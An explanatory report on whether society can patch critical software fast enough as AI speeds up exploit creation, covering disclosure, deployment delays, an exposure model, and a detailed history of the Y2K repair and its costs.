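# Could society patch its critical systems fast enough to withstand AI attackers? Lessons from Y2K, Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the repairs of 2026

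## How a software fix reaches the machines that need it

Software makers routinely publish patches to fix faults, and the people who run the software install them, mostly on their own schedule. Occasionally a fault affects something so widely used that many organisations have to make the same repair at the same time. This happened with two-digit dates before the year 2000, the Heartbleed flaw in 2014 and Log4Shell in 2021. In late 2026, flaws that AI had found in PHP and Java, two programming languages behind much of the web and of business computing, forced two more such repairs.

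Power grids, hospitals, banks and waterworks depend on software patches. Patching has worked as well as it has partly because attackers were slow too. Scarce experts needed days or weeks to turn news of a fault into a working attack, and defenders used that time to patch. AI now does much of that work in hours. Whether patching can keep up depends on which steps take up the time between the discovery of a fault and the repair of the last machine.

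In this report, a vulnerability, or flaw, is a fault that an attacker can use to make software do something it should not. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a change to software that removes a fault, and patching means installing that change on running systems. Remediation is everything needed to end the exposure, including finding the affected systems, patching them, replacing stolen keys and checking the result.

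### From discovery to release

The CERT Coordination Center has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988, and its publication *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes who does what. A finder discovers the flaw. A reporter, often the same person, tells the vendor, which makes or maintains the product. A coordinator may help several parties coordinate their work. Deployers, the people who run the software, install the fix.

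An attacker who finds a flaw does not report it, and the flaw becomes a zero-day, a vulnerability attacked before a patch is available. Other finders usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maintainers, and sometimes large operators, before the public, so that a fix is ready when the flaw is announced. The agreed period of secrecy is called an embargo.

Delays can begin as soon as someone tries to report a flaw. The person reporting it may struggle to find a contact at the vendor, and some vendors never answer. Those that do must confirm the report and prioritize it against their other work. Many flaws are also in a dependency, a software component built into another program, often without the user's knowledge. Dozens of vendors with different release schedules may then have to coordinate their fixes, and the embargo, the period when the flaw is kept secret, has to be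 long enough for all of them. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties share the secret and as they keep it longer.

AI has made even small leaks about unpublished software flaws dangerous. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what one such flaw was about but could still find it with AI agents, well before the public patch. An embargo may now offer very little protection if the flaw's general topic leaks, even if the details stay secret.

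In the bug records used in *Talos* (2017), the wait for a patch averaged about a month and a half. For the eight flaws whose patches took more than a day to create, 89% of the time went into constructing the fix rather than sorting the report or testing. AI should help most with this step because it writes patches quickly, but those patches may not work. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models of mid-2026 repair six serious flaws. They counted a patch as a success only if it closed every known route of attack and left the program's behaviour otherwise unchanged. Few patches succeeded. Some closed one route but left another open, and others passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Stronger models have come out since, but a patch that only looks finished is worse than a late one, so the schedule still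 has to allow time for skilled review.

Finally, the vendor releases the patch with a short advisory. The flaw normally has a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

### From release to a repaired machine

The work now passes from one vendor to thousands or millions of deployers, who must first learn that they have the flaw. In *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US standards institute NIST, Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) ask organisations to track their software down to individual packages and libraries, but concede that a complete inventory may be impossible. Scanning tools help, but many rely on the US National Vulnerability Database, where flaws take an average of 15 days to appear, according to Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps*. Some machines have no attentive owner. The Center for AI Safety's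 *Cybersecurity and AI* reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA often needs subpoenas to identify who owns a vulnerable infrastructure system.

Security staff and managers have argued for decades about whether to install a patch at once or test it first. Installing at once gives attackers the least time but risks breaking something that people need. Testing lowers that risk, but it takes staff, lengthens the exposure and may still miss the problem. Souppaya and Scarfone list further reasons for delay that don't involve carelessness. A machine may be due for a restart only during a monthly outage. Other programs that exchange data with the patched one may need updating too. In regulated sectors, the manufacturer may have to test and certify the change, and an owner who installs it without the manufacturer's approval can lose the warranty. Managing all this takes ongoing coordination.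 *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022), for example, draws on minutes from more than four years of patch meetings between two healthcare organisations.

These obstacles occur together in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and production lines. Unlike an office, which can restart its laptops overnight, a plant that must run continuously has to plan a shutdown.

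How fast a fix is installed depends a good deal on who controls the installation. According to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, cloud providers and vendors that distribute through app stores can often reach most customers quickly, traditional software stays unpatched until its owner acts, and embedded devices may need new firmware or physical replacement, which may never happen. Even a well-run automatic service takes days. Microsoft's Windows Autopatch typically needs seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart only on day 11, according to the timetable used in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic. A legacy system, one still in use although its software is out of support or hard to change, may have no patch to install, a problem that the WannaCry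 attack of 2017 made famous.

People often skip checking that a fix has taken effect. Some patches need a restart or a change of settings, so a machine can hold the new files and still run the old code. Restoring an old backup or resetting a device to its factory state can also remove the fix. A patch can't recover what an attacker has already taken, so Heartbleed, a flaw that could leak secret keys, required new keys as well as new software.

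Together, the deployers' stages usually take months. Poireault (2026), in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*, reports a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were already known to be using.

### Why a patch reveals the flaw

Publishing a patch starts the repair but also shows attackers where to look, because anyone with the old and new versions of a program can compare them. Many flaws are missing checks, where the program accepts input it should refuse, and the natural fix is to add the check. The new check's position in the code shows where the old version went wrong, and its condition describes the input that triggers the flaw. Leaving the details out of the advisory hides little from someone who reads the change itself.

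*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, 2008) showed that a computer could turn a patch into an exploit without a human analyst. The researchers' system compared the two versions of a program and worked out an input that the new version would reject and the old one would mishandle. It succeeded on five Microsoft programs, usually within minutes and once in under 30 seconds. The method covered only flaws whose repair adds a check, and the researchers counted any input that made the program behave unsafely as an exploit, even if it only caused a crash. But their argument about distribution still holds. They wrote that anyone with a patch "should be considered armed with an exploit," because vendors release patches in waves and those who receive one first can attack those still waiting. At the time, it took about a day for 80% of machines even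 to check Windows Update for a new patch.

For years practice lagged behind that warning, because turning a crash into control of a machine still took experts. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. AI removes that delay. In their own tests, a model built eight complete exploits from Windows patches, at about $2,000 each, before Autopatch was scheduled to deliver the update to any device. Google has since reported an AI framework that turns patches into exploits without human involvement (Riley 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

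Open-source developers often write fixes in public, which creates an additional period when attackers can read a fix that ordinary users can't yet install. For the Firefox browser patches that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median time from a fix appearing in the public code to its release was 19 days. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave such fixes to a model that anyone can download, and it compromised six successive Firefox releases, taking less than two days each time. The same attempt on Google's Chrome failed.

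Withholding patches doesn't protect users, because the flaw remains and others can find it. Vendors can instead shorten the time between the first public trace of a fix and its arrival on machines.

### How many systems are still exposed?

A small model shows what that interval is worth. It needs two quantities. The patching half-life, h, is the time in which half of the systems that will ever be patched have been patched. The unpatched remainder, L, is the share of affected systems that stays vulnerable for years or for good. If patching begins on the day of release, the share still vulnerable after t days is

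V(t) = L + (1 − L) × 2^(−t/h)

The first term never shrinks, while the second starts at 1 − L and halves every h days. The round numbers are illustrative and were not measured from any real repair.

A flaw might affect 1,000,000 systems, with a patching half-life of 30 days and a remainder of 5%. The number still exposed when attacks begin depends on the time to exploit, which is the time from public disclosure or patch release to the first attack. If the first attack comes on day 180, six half-lives have passed and about 65,000 systems are exposed, most of them in the remainder. If it comes on day 30, 525,000 are exposed. If it comes on day 1, about 978,000 are exposed, including many whose owners would count as prompt by any ordinary standard.

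| Patching half-life | Exposed on day 1 | Exposed on day 30 | Exposed on day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 978,000 | 525,000 | 65,000 |
| 15 days | 957,000 | 288,000 | 50,000 |
| 6 hours | 109,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

If a great effort halved the half-life to 15 days, it would protect about 237,000 more systems from an attacker who needs a month, but only about 21,000 more from one who needs a day. Getting even half of the million systems safe by day 1 would require a half-life of about 22 hours. Speeding up the present process somewhat, with its meetings and monthly outages, would not be enough.

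Installing a fix before disclosure helps against next-day attacks. If half of the systems, evenly chosen, had the fix when the news broke, the day-1 figure would fall to about 489,000 even if no one's half-life changed. A cloud provider can do this by patching its own machines under embargo, but a million separate owners can't be told in confidence. Automatic updates that arrive within hours also work, but they leave no time for most of the testing that deployers now do, so a bad update reaches everybody as fast as a good one.

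Deployers can also protect a machine without patching it, by switching off the vulnerable feature, putting a firewall in front of the machine or taking it off the network. These measures are second best where a patch exists because, as Souppaya and Scarfone note, only patching or upgrading removes the flaw without removing function. But they can protect the machines that remain unpatched however fast patching becomes, and they can already be in place when a zero-day attack begins. That matters if Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* is right that the average time to exploit, in its records of attacked flaws, has fallen to minus seven days, meaning that attacks came first. In Coker (2026), *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*, Dick O'Brien of the security firm Symantec says organisations should assume that attackers will get an exploit to work. Some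 protections require little effort from individual owners. The Center for AI Safety credits firewalls built into personal computers and internet providers' networks as a main reason that self-spreading worms like Conficker have become rare.

The model leaves out a good deal, including how much each system matters. It counts a spare laptop the same as the controller of a city's water pumps, and the systems that are slow to be patched are disproportionately like the controller. If 5% of systems remain unpatched, they could include much of what society most needs to protect.

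A system can also be exposed without being compromised. An attacker with an exploit still has to find targets, reach them and avoid detection, and most flaws never attract that effort. Of the 63,862 CVEs that Tenable counted between January 2024 and September 2025, only 2.6% had a public demonstration of how to trigger them. Cheap AI labour may raise that share. The count of exposed systems can also understate compromise, because it drops a system patched on day 20 even if an attacker got in on day 2.

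Finally, h varies from owner to owner. SecurityScorecard, a firm that rates organisations' security from outside, found that organisations with ten or fewer open flaws on the internet closed half of them in about a month, while those with hundreds took a year. Utilities, at a median of 270 days, were among the faster sectors. When quick and slow owners are counted together, the share of flaws still open drops early and then levels off. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 3*, an older study of nearly 300 organisations, found this pattern. The median time to remediate was 100 days, but a quarter of flaws were still open after a year, whereas steady halving every 100 days would have left 8%. Fitting the formula to those two figures gives a half-life of about 65 days and a remainder of 23%, both much worse than in the worked example. However, these figures describe routine flaws, and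 owners hurry when a flaw makes the news, as the largest websites did in the first days after Heartbleed.

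## The Year 2000 repair: how it was organised and what it cost

The Year 2000 (Y2K) repair was probably the largest coordinated software repair ever attempted. It was easier than later repairs in that no attacker was looking for the fault, so nobody needed secrecy, and everyone knew years ahead when most of the failures would come. It was harder in that much of the date fault was in programs that organisations had written for themselves decades earlier, so each organisation had to find and correct its own. With Heartbleed, the maintainers of one library could fix the fault once for everybody else to install.

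### How the fault worked

In the 1960s computer memory was expensive, so programmers saved space by storing years as two digits, with 68 meaning 1968. A program that does this can't tell 2000 from 1900. Suppose it calculates a pensioner's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For someone born in 1930, it correctly gets 99 − 30 = 69 in 1999, but in 2000 it gets 00 − 30 = −30. If the program pays pensions only to people aged 65 or over, this person's payments stop.

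Some wrong dates would have had less visible effects. Loeb (2026) explains in *New Initials, Old Issues* that a system might keep running despite the error, save the wrong number in its records or fail entirely, and that it was almost impossible to predict which. Unnoticed errors were a particular worry because other systems could copy the bad data.

Two-digit years began as a way to save memory, and official standards helped them last. A US federal standard of 1968 specified six digits for a date, two of them for the year, and a national standard of 1971 also allowed the short form. Also in 1971, the computer scientist Robert Bemer published what Loeb identifies as the first warning, asking for "extreme caution" with two-digit years. Memory later became cheap, but by then many programs exchanged dates in the short form, and an organisation that changed its date format alone would have broken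 the exchange.

Some of the failures came well before 2000. An affected program fails when it first handles a date in that year, so one that deals with five-year loans fails in 1995. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a US Commerce Department report, cites surveys in which most firms had already had some failures. Those firms could fix them a few at a time. A smaller problem was that 2000 was a leap year, unlike most years that end a century, so a program that treated every such year as an ordinary one would reject 29 February.

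### Four digits or a window

The thorough repair was to expand the year field so that it stored all four digits. This works through the year 9999, but programmers had to convert every stored record, including the archives, and change every program that read them. If a partner organisation still sent two-digit years, they also needed a data bridge, a small program that translated dates passing between the two systems.

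Windowing was quicker because it leaves the stored data alone. Programmers choose a pivot year and add a rule that supplies the missing century. With a pivot of 20, any number below 20 belongs to the 2000s and the rest belong to the 1900s:

| Stored digits | Year the program reads |
|---|---|
| 00 | 2000 |
| 19 | 2019 |
| 20 | 1920 |
| 99 | 1999 |

After the repair, the program reads 00 as 2000 and 30 as 1930, so in 2000 it correctly calculates that the pensioner born in 1930 is 70. Ages stay correct until the end of 2019. On 1 January 2020 the original fault returns, because the program reads the new year, 20, as 1920 and calculates the pensioner's age as −10.

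A later pivot would delay the failure, but two digits can distinguish only a hundred years, so adding a year to the end of the window removes one from the start. Even in 2000, a pivot of 20 would misread the birth years of the oldest pensioners, turning 1915 into 2015. IBM describes a version that reads 00 to 50 as 2000 to 2050. It would work until 2051 and might suit a stock-control program, but it would be useless for pensions because it would get the birth year wrong for everyone born in the first half of the twentieth century.

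Systems that exchange two-digit years also have to use the same pivot. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, warned about mismatches. If one organisation uses a pivot of 20 and its partner uses IBM's rule, the digits 35 mean 1935 to the first and 2035 to the second. The exchange can go wrong even if each system passes its own tests.

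Some of the postponed failures arrived on schedule. Splunk, whose software many companies use to search their computer logs, had to issue a patch in late 2019 because its product recognised two-digit years only up to 19. Unpatched copies would have misdated new records. New York City's parking meters stopped accepting cards on 1 January 2020, apparently because nobody had extended an end date in the payment software. That mistake is related but does not necessarily involve a window.

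These were nuisances, but a window is a safe repair only if someone still remembers it twenty years and several staff changes later. In February 2000 the Senate Special Committee told organisations to replace their temporary fixes with permanent ones. It added that most repairs outside the United States were cruder, because the owners had set their computers' clocks back.

### The campaign in five phases

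The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published the standard guide for US federal agencies, *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1997). The guide divided the work into five phases.

The awareness phase meant persuading senior managers that the problem was theirs. The head of the computer section couldn't order the repair alone, because it crossed departments and competed with other projects for money. In the assessment phase, an agency listed all its systems, worked out which of its functions depended on each one, and noted which systems it couldn't repair because their source code was missing. In renovation, it converted, replaced or retired the systems. In validation, it tested the repaired systems, and in implementation it put them into service, sometimes running the old and new versions side by side until staff trusted the new one.

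Organisations struggled to list all their computer systems then, as they still do. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review of the lessons from Y2K, reports the government's Y2K chief as saying that no federal agency had a complete list before the repair began. Agencies had to compile one to meet the deadline.

Testing was the largest part of the work. According to the GAO guide, it would take over a year and use more than half of a programme's resources. In the Talos bug records, by contrast, writing the fix took most of the time. A date repair was usually simple to write, but an agency had to make many of them in programs that exchanged data, and any repair could disrupt other programs. Testers therefore checked each program alone, then with the programs it worked with, then as part of the whole system, and finally with real operational data. They often needed separate machines,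 because moving the clock forward on a live system could contaminate its records.

The US Defense Department went furthest. For each main mission, it traced the path that information took through its systems to find every system the mission relied on, then tested the path from end to end. According to the GAO review, the department carried out 31 major tests of this kind, along with 36 operational evaluations and 56 large integration tests.

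According to GAO's guide, formal tests find 80–90% of software errors, and the rest appear only in use. GAO therefore wanted the last tests finished by the autumn of 1999, to leave time to correct errors found afterwards, which meant renovation had to end by mid-1998. The agencies were late from the start. By the end of August 1997, only 12 of the 24 largest had finished their assessment, and the other 12 accounted for about 70% of the expected federal cost.

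In the final weeks, many agencies banned all changes to avoid introducing errors into systems they had already tested. This was sensible when the deadline was a fixed date, but it would be dangerous against attackers because it would also delay patches for newly found flaws. The whole approach, including year-long tests that took more than half of the effort, depended on the fact that the threat could not arrive early.

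### Deciding what to fix first

GAO assumed from the start that agencies might lack the time and staff to repair everything. Its guide told them to sort their systems into three groups: those critical to the agency's mission, which they had to fix; those that supported important functions, which they should fix; and marginal ones, which could wait. It also told them to rank systems by how much harm a failure would do and when it would happen. For example, an agency could fix a loan program that would fail in 1998 before a payroll program that would not fail until January 2000.

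The ranking also helped with embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts, heating systems and medical devices. Owners often didn't know which chips kept track of the date, and they couldn't fix a chip by editing a program. The city government of Washington, DC, listed over 63,000 items with such chips, from traffic signals to defibrillators, and decided that 25,000 were critical and needed replacing.

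Estimates of the danger from chips fell steeply as people tested them. According to the Senate Special Committee, the projected failure rate was 2–3% in late 1998 and early 1999, but analysis of tests in the last quarter of 1999 put it at 0.001%. For a million chips, that meant ten failures instead of 20,000 to 30,000. The final report of the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations, said that a chip's "failure" often meant wrong information on a manager's screen with no interruption of the service, and complained that too few people had asked what a failure would do.

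In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) wrote that it still could not predict what would happen on 1 January 2000 because the data did not exist. Nobody could rule out serious trouble, so agencies also had to plan for failures. Each wrote a contingency plan that ranked its functions, listed what would trigger the plan and described how to keep working without the computer. A second plan covered the days around New Year, with staff on call and fresh backups.

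Some of the workarounds were simple. In December 1999 three states had not finished testing their link to the national register of problem drivers. The Office of Management and Budget's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999) suggests that, if the link failed, officials there could ask a new resident's previous state for the person's driving record. Plans like this would also be useful in a cyberattack, as long as enough people still know how to do the work by hand. But unlike the Year 2000 bug, attackers can interfere with a workaround or strike again once the system is back.

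### Who coordinated the work

The US government started slowly. A House subcommittee held the first congressional hearing in April 1996 and later began grading agencies on public report cards. The Energy Department said the report cards got its senior managers' attention. From May 1997 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, required agencies to report their progress every quarter. In February 1998 President Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion and put John Koskinen in charge.

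The council could press federal agencies hard, which some of them needed. In January 1998 the Federal Aviation Administration had no central Y2K management, no full inventory and no schedule. After criticism from GAO it set up a strong programme office and finished work on most of its systems in June 1999. Agencies could also rehire retired staff without the usual cut in pay, and pay programmers extra to stay. In October 1998 Congress added an emergency fund of $3.35 billion for needs that agencies discovered late. The Treasury said it could not have repaired some critical processes without this money and the freedom to shift its own funds.

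The council had no general power to command private companies, and the Senate Special Committee thought there was too little time for new regulation except in industries that already had strong regulators. Koskinen's council instead formed more than 25 working groups, one for each sector, in which a federal agency worked with the trade associations. Through them it reached over 250 organisations. Companies answered the council's questions voluntarily, and GAO found that it lacked information on railways, the health sector and local police. GAO suggested that the council consider a legal duty to disclose if companies did not respond voluntarily. Later council reports covered rail and health care.

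Companies had kept quiet partly for legal reasons. A company that told others a product was safe could be sued if it was wrong, and competitors who shared information risked breaking antitrust law. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 limited liability for statements made in good faith and eased the antitrust concern. According to the GAO review, large telephone companies then offered to share what they knew with smaller ones, and leaders of the electricity industry held regional meetings about faulty chips and how to test for them. Another law, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits over Y2K failures. The council credited the 1998 act with making more disclosure possible, though the approaching deadline must also have made companies more willing to talk.

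This kind of sharing only partly carries over to security. Publishing which chips failed a date test helped everyone without doing harm, but a public list of unpatched systems would help attackers as well as defenders.

The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, reminded public companies that the ban on misleading investors covered Y2K, and it took action against brokers who failed to report their readiness. US bank supervisors set a deadline for each stage of the work. Banks had to largely finish testing their own critical systems by the end of 1998 and have the repaired versions in service by the middle of 1999. Banks also tested together, and Brown and Campbell describe a series of cross-border trials that covered 34 payment systems and 500 financial institutions.

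The British government set up a body called Action 2000 in 1997. It first urged smaller businesses to act and later published colour-coded assessments of essential services. American industries assessed one another without a central body. Telephone companies examined the readiness of the power industry, banks examined the telephone companies, and the power industry examined both. Each had good reason to ask awkward questions, because another industry's failure could shut it down.

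International coordination came last. When the United Nations first called the national Y2K officials together, in December 1998, delegates came from about 120 countries, "probably half of whom weren't sure why they were there," as Koskinen later said. In June 1999 more than 170 countries sent delegates, and nearly all of them had begun a serious national effort by then. The International Y2K Cooperation Center started work in February 1999 with money from the World Bank. It shared information but made no repairs itself. It sent a bulletin to more than 400 correspondents about every ten days, helped organise 45 regional conferences and ran a website where countries could learn from those ahead of them.

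Late starters benefited more than expected from earlier repair work. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, repairing business software cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996, and forecasters expected a shortage of programmers to push the price above $4 by 1998. Instead, it fell to a few cents because automated tools became very good at finding and correcting dates. Early starters had also identified which kinds of equipment were at risk, so others did not have to test everything again. The center had reason to be generous in describing its own work, but the fall in price plausibly explains how countries that began in 1999 could finish.

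### How ready the systems were

The best figures are for the US government's mission-critical systems. Only 21% were ready in May 1997. *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says* (Dorobek, 1999) reported that 99% were ready by November 1999. On 14 December, the Office of Management and Budget counted 6,167 of 6,175 as ready, or 99.9%, and most of the remaining eight did administrative work. Over 97% of the less important systems were ready too.

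These numbers are far better than the usual record of patching. About 0.1% of critical systems remained unrepaired, compared with the 23% that fitted Cyentia's figures for routine flaws. But the agencies had more than two and a half years to raise the repaired share from 21%, and they were reporting on themselves. Audits and independent tests give some reason to believe them. Defense Department auditors alone issued more than 200 reports on the department's progress, and many agencies paid independent testers to repeat their work.

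Readiness was lower where the federal government had less control. In December 1999 only 41 of 55 states and territories had systems ready for all ten of the main federal programmes they ran, such as food stamps and unemployment insurance. In the private sector, Brown and Campbell judged energy, finance, telecommunications and transport to be the best prepared, and education, health care and small businesses the worst. Much of the most important infrastructure was therefore ahead, whereas in ordinary patching the computers that run physical equipment are often among the last to be fixed. A deadline everyone could see and questions from customers, regulators and Congress seem to have overcome the usual reasons for delay, though the work took years and was very expensive.

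### What it cost

Nobody kept a single account of the spending, and the estimates differ widely:

| What the estimate covers | Amount | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| World | $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist |
| World | $320 billion | International Data Corporation, a market research firm |
| World, private sector only | $200 billion | The UN-backed cooperation center |
| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner Group, a consultancy |
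| United States | $134 billion | International Data Corporation |
| United States | About $100 billion | The US Commerce Department |
| US federal government | $8.38 billion | The federal budget office |

The federal figure is the most reliable because it adds up the costs that agencies reported for fiscal years 1996 to 2000. The Defense Department reported $3.6 billion and the Treasury $1.7 billion. Almost half of the total fell in fiscal 1999, the last full year before the deadline. The figure includes the cost of finding faults, testing and preparing for failures, in heating systems as well as computers. It leaves out replacements that agencies would have bought anyway and the federal share of what the states spent on their systems.

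Brown and Campbell drew on several estimates they considered conservative and put the cost to the United States at about $100 billion, or $365 per resident, with spending peaking at about $30 billion a year in 1998 and 1999. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Putting Y2K Behind It, Commerce Dept. Says* gives a total of $114 billion for 1995 to 2001. Both totals are well below Gartner's range.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from how costs were estimated. The Senate Special Committee found no agreed method, and says that many organisations multiplied their lines of code by a standard price, often one dollar. Repairing an accounting program of 500,000 lines would cost $500,000 at that price, but $15,000 at three cents a line, which is closer to what the work cost by the end. An estimate that kept the early price of one dollar could therefore be far too high for organisations that started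 late.

New equipment also makes the cost hard to estimate. Many organisations replaced old systems with faster and better ones instead of repairing them. If a company would have bought the same computers in 2002 anyway, Y2K added only the expense of buying them early. An estimate that counts the full price will be much larger than one that doesn't, and both are defensible.

Countries also spent very different amounts. The cooperation center compared 50 of them with an index that adjusts spending for the number of automated systems in each country. Sweden scored $318 and Bulgaria $2. Since both got through New Year without serious trouble, critics soon asked whether countries like Sweden had wasted most of what they spent.

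## Did the Year 2000 repair prevent a disaster?

On 1 January 2000, power stations kept running almost everywhere, aircraft landed safely and bank balances were intact. The quiet New Year could mean either that the repair had worked or that the date fault had never been very dangerous. Arthur (2000) satirizes this problem in *The last word on Y2K* with a story about a German town that hires rat preventers at great expense before the year 1000. When no rats appear, the town's leaders complain that they have paid for nothing.

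To settle whether the repair prevented a disaster, someone has to estimate what would have happened without it. People arguing about this also mix up three claims that need different evidence: that some repair was necessary, that all the spending was necessary, and that a catastrophe was likely. Someone can consistently believe that the fault needed repairing and that much of the money was wasted.

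### The case that the danger was overstated

The Australian economist John Quiggin made the fullest case against the repair in *The Y2K scare* (2004). He accepts that the work prevented some minor problems but argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He thinks most organisations should have left their systems alone and repaired any that broke, an approach called "fix on failure", and that only a few critical systems needed more.

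He points out that computer faults are common and that offices know how to work around them. Where a failure would be dangerous, engineers build in independent backups or make the equipment fail safely, such as a level-crossing gate that drops shut when it loses power. He also thought it very unlikely that embedded chips depended on the correct date, because if they did, changing a battery would reset the clock and immediately stop the equipment.

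Quiggin's best evidence came from 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year and their accounting programs had to handle the new date. The consultancy Gartner expected 35% of all failures to come in 1999 and the other 65% on or after 1 January 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin concluded that the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero, even if everyone stopped making repairs.

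This inference is reasonable but weaker than it looks. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been one, there would still have been about a 37% chance of seeing none, and the expected number for 2000 would have been about two. Many owners had also repaired their critical systems by 1999, so the lack of failures in that year was partly due to the repairs whose value is in dispute. Quiggin replies that some badly prepared organisations also got through the change of financial year.

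Quiggin blames incentives for how few people acted on the evidence. A manager who recommended waiting would gain little by being right and would be blamed if anything broke, while one who recommended a full repair could credit it with any quiet New Year. The fear of lawsuits made this worse, especially in the United States and other English-speaking countries, which also pursued repairs most enthusiastically. These incentives explain how overspending could happen, but fear of a lawsuit can also push managers to make repairs they should have made anyway.

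### What broke in tests and what broke in January

In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), Martyn Thomas calls the repair a major success. He had led international Y2K services for the consultancy Deloitte and audited the Y2K programme of Britain's air traffic service, so he knew the work closely but also had a stake in its reputation.

He lists serious faults that people found in time. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down. Chrysler tried the same thing at a car factory in 1997, and the security system would not let anybody in or out. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found date problems in about three. Even those few mattered, because Kraft would have had to destroy any food it could not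 be sure was properly cooked.

A fault in a test does not prove that a disaster was coming. The reactor shut down, as Quiggin would expect of well-designed equipment, and staff could presumably have opened the factory gates within hours. But an earlier accident counts against his view that machinery would not depend on dates. On 31 December 1996, the 366th day of a leap year, the control system of an aluminium plant calculated a zero where it could accept only a positive number. The system stopped immediately, which damaged equipment. Staff at a sister plant with the same software heard in time and switched to manual control.

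Testers missed some Year 2000 faults. The US Defense Department could not process any data from its intelligence satellites for two and a half hours, and for several days afterwards it got only a trickle of data from five satellites. According to Thomas, a faulty Y2K repair caused the failure, so the case is as much evidence of the danger of bad fixes as of the bug itself.

A failure in the Down's syndrome screening service in Sheffield did more lasting harm. The service relied on PathLAN, a computer system that nine hospitals used. From January 2000 PathLAN got pregnant women's dates of birth wrong, which mattered because the chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome rises with the mother's age. More than 150 women received incorrect results, and women who should have been in the high-risk group were told they needed no further tests. Nobody discovered the error until a health visitor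 in Yorkshire noticed how many babies were being born with the condition. Fix on failure works only if somebody notices the failure, and a plausible wrong number in a medical record, unlike a jammed ticket machine, can go unnoticed for months.

Other failures sounded worse than they were. The International Y2K Cooperation Center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000) lists a fault at Japan's Shika nuclear plant, but it was in the weather monitoring and reporting system and did not affect power generation. Thomas also repeats a claim that 15 reactors shut down in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The center's sample of confirmed faults includes none of these shutdowns, and the Spanish government told the center of only two non-critical faults at nuclear plants.

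Kidney dialysis machines caused more concern because the automatic disinfecting feature on certain models did not work properly, which could have spread infections between patients. The center sent a worldwide alert on 3 January and later said it knew of no injuries. In the United States, an ordinary patching failure left some shoppers with duplicate charges on their cards, because retailers had not installed a free software upgrade issued in 1999.

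Nobody has a reliable total of Year 2000 failures. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem noticed that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the cooperation center's website, although reliable news services had described incidents in many of them. An organisation gains nothing by publicising a fault it has already fixed, so the record misses many small failures, though a long power cut or a closed bank would be hard to hide.

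### Did the unprepared countries really do nothing?

Countries that prepared late should be the best evidence of what would have happened without the repair. In September 1999 the Senate committee warned that failures abroad could "wash up on our shores" and named China, Russia and Italy as particular worries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. Italy's official Y2K body had first met only that February, and the country repaired only its critical systems. When the cooperation center forecast limited disruption, an analyst told the trade paper Computerworld that it was "ridiculous" to think Italy and Spain were suddenly ready. In the end, two Italian courthouses had trouble with dates and some smaller faults appeared, but essential services continued.

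Italy had still spent a good deal of money. Thomas reproduces the cooperation center's figures for 1999, which use telephone lines as a rough measure of how many automated systems each country had:

| Country | Spending in 1999 | Telephone lines | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

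On these figures Italy spent half as much per line as the United States, but comparing a single year understates the gap because the United States had started much earlier. International Data Corporation (IDC) estimated total American spending at $134 billion, or about $780 per line, which is eight times what Italy spent per line in 1999. Any Italian spending before 1999 would narrow that gap somewhat. Italy did far less than the United States, but it is not a good example of a country that did nothing.

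Critics also cite Russia and South Korea, but Quiggin's paper gives no spending figure for either. Russia's defence ministry did not have time to examine its programs line by line, according to Nextgov (1999). The Senate committee's list of reported glitches, which the committee could not verify, includes a boiler pump failure that left 8,900 people in the Russian far east without heat. In South Korea, about 900 families lost their heating, and a court summoned 170 people to appear in January 1900. None of these failures came close to a national emergency.

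Defenders of the repair have several explanations for why the late starters escaped, and each predicts something different.

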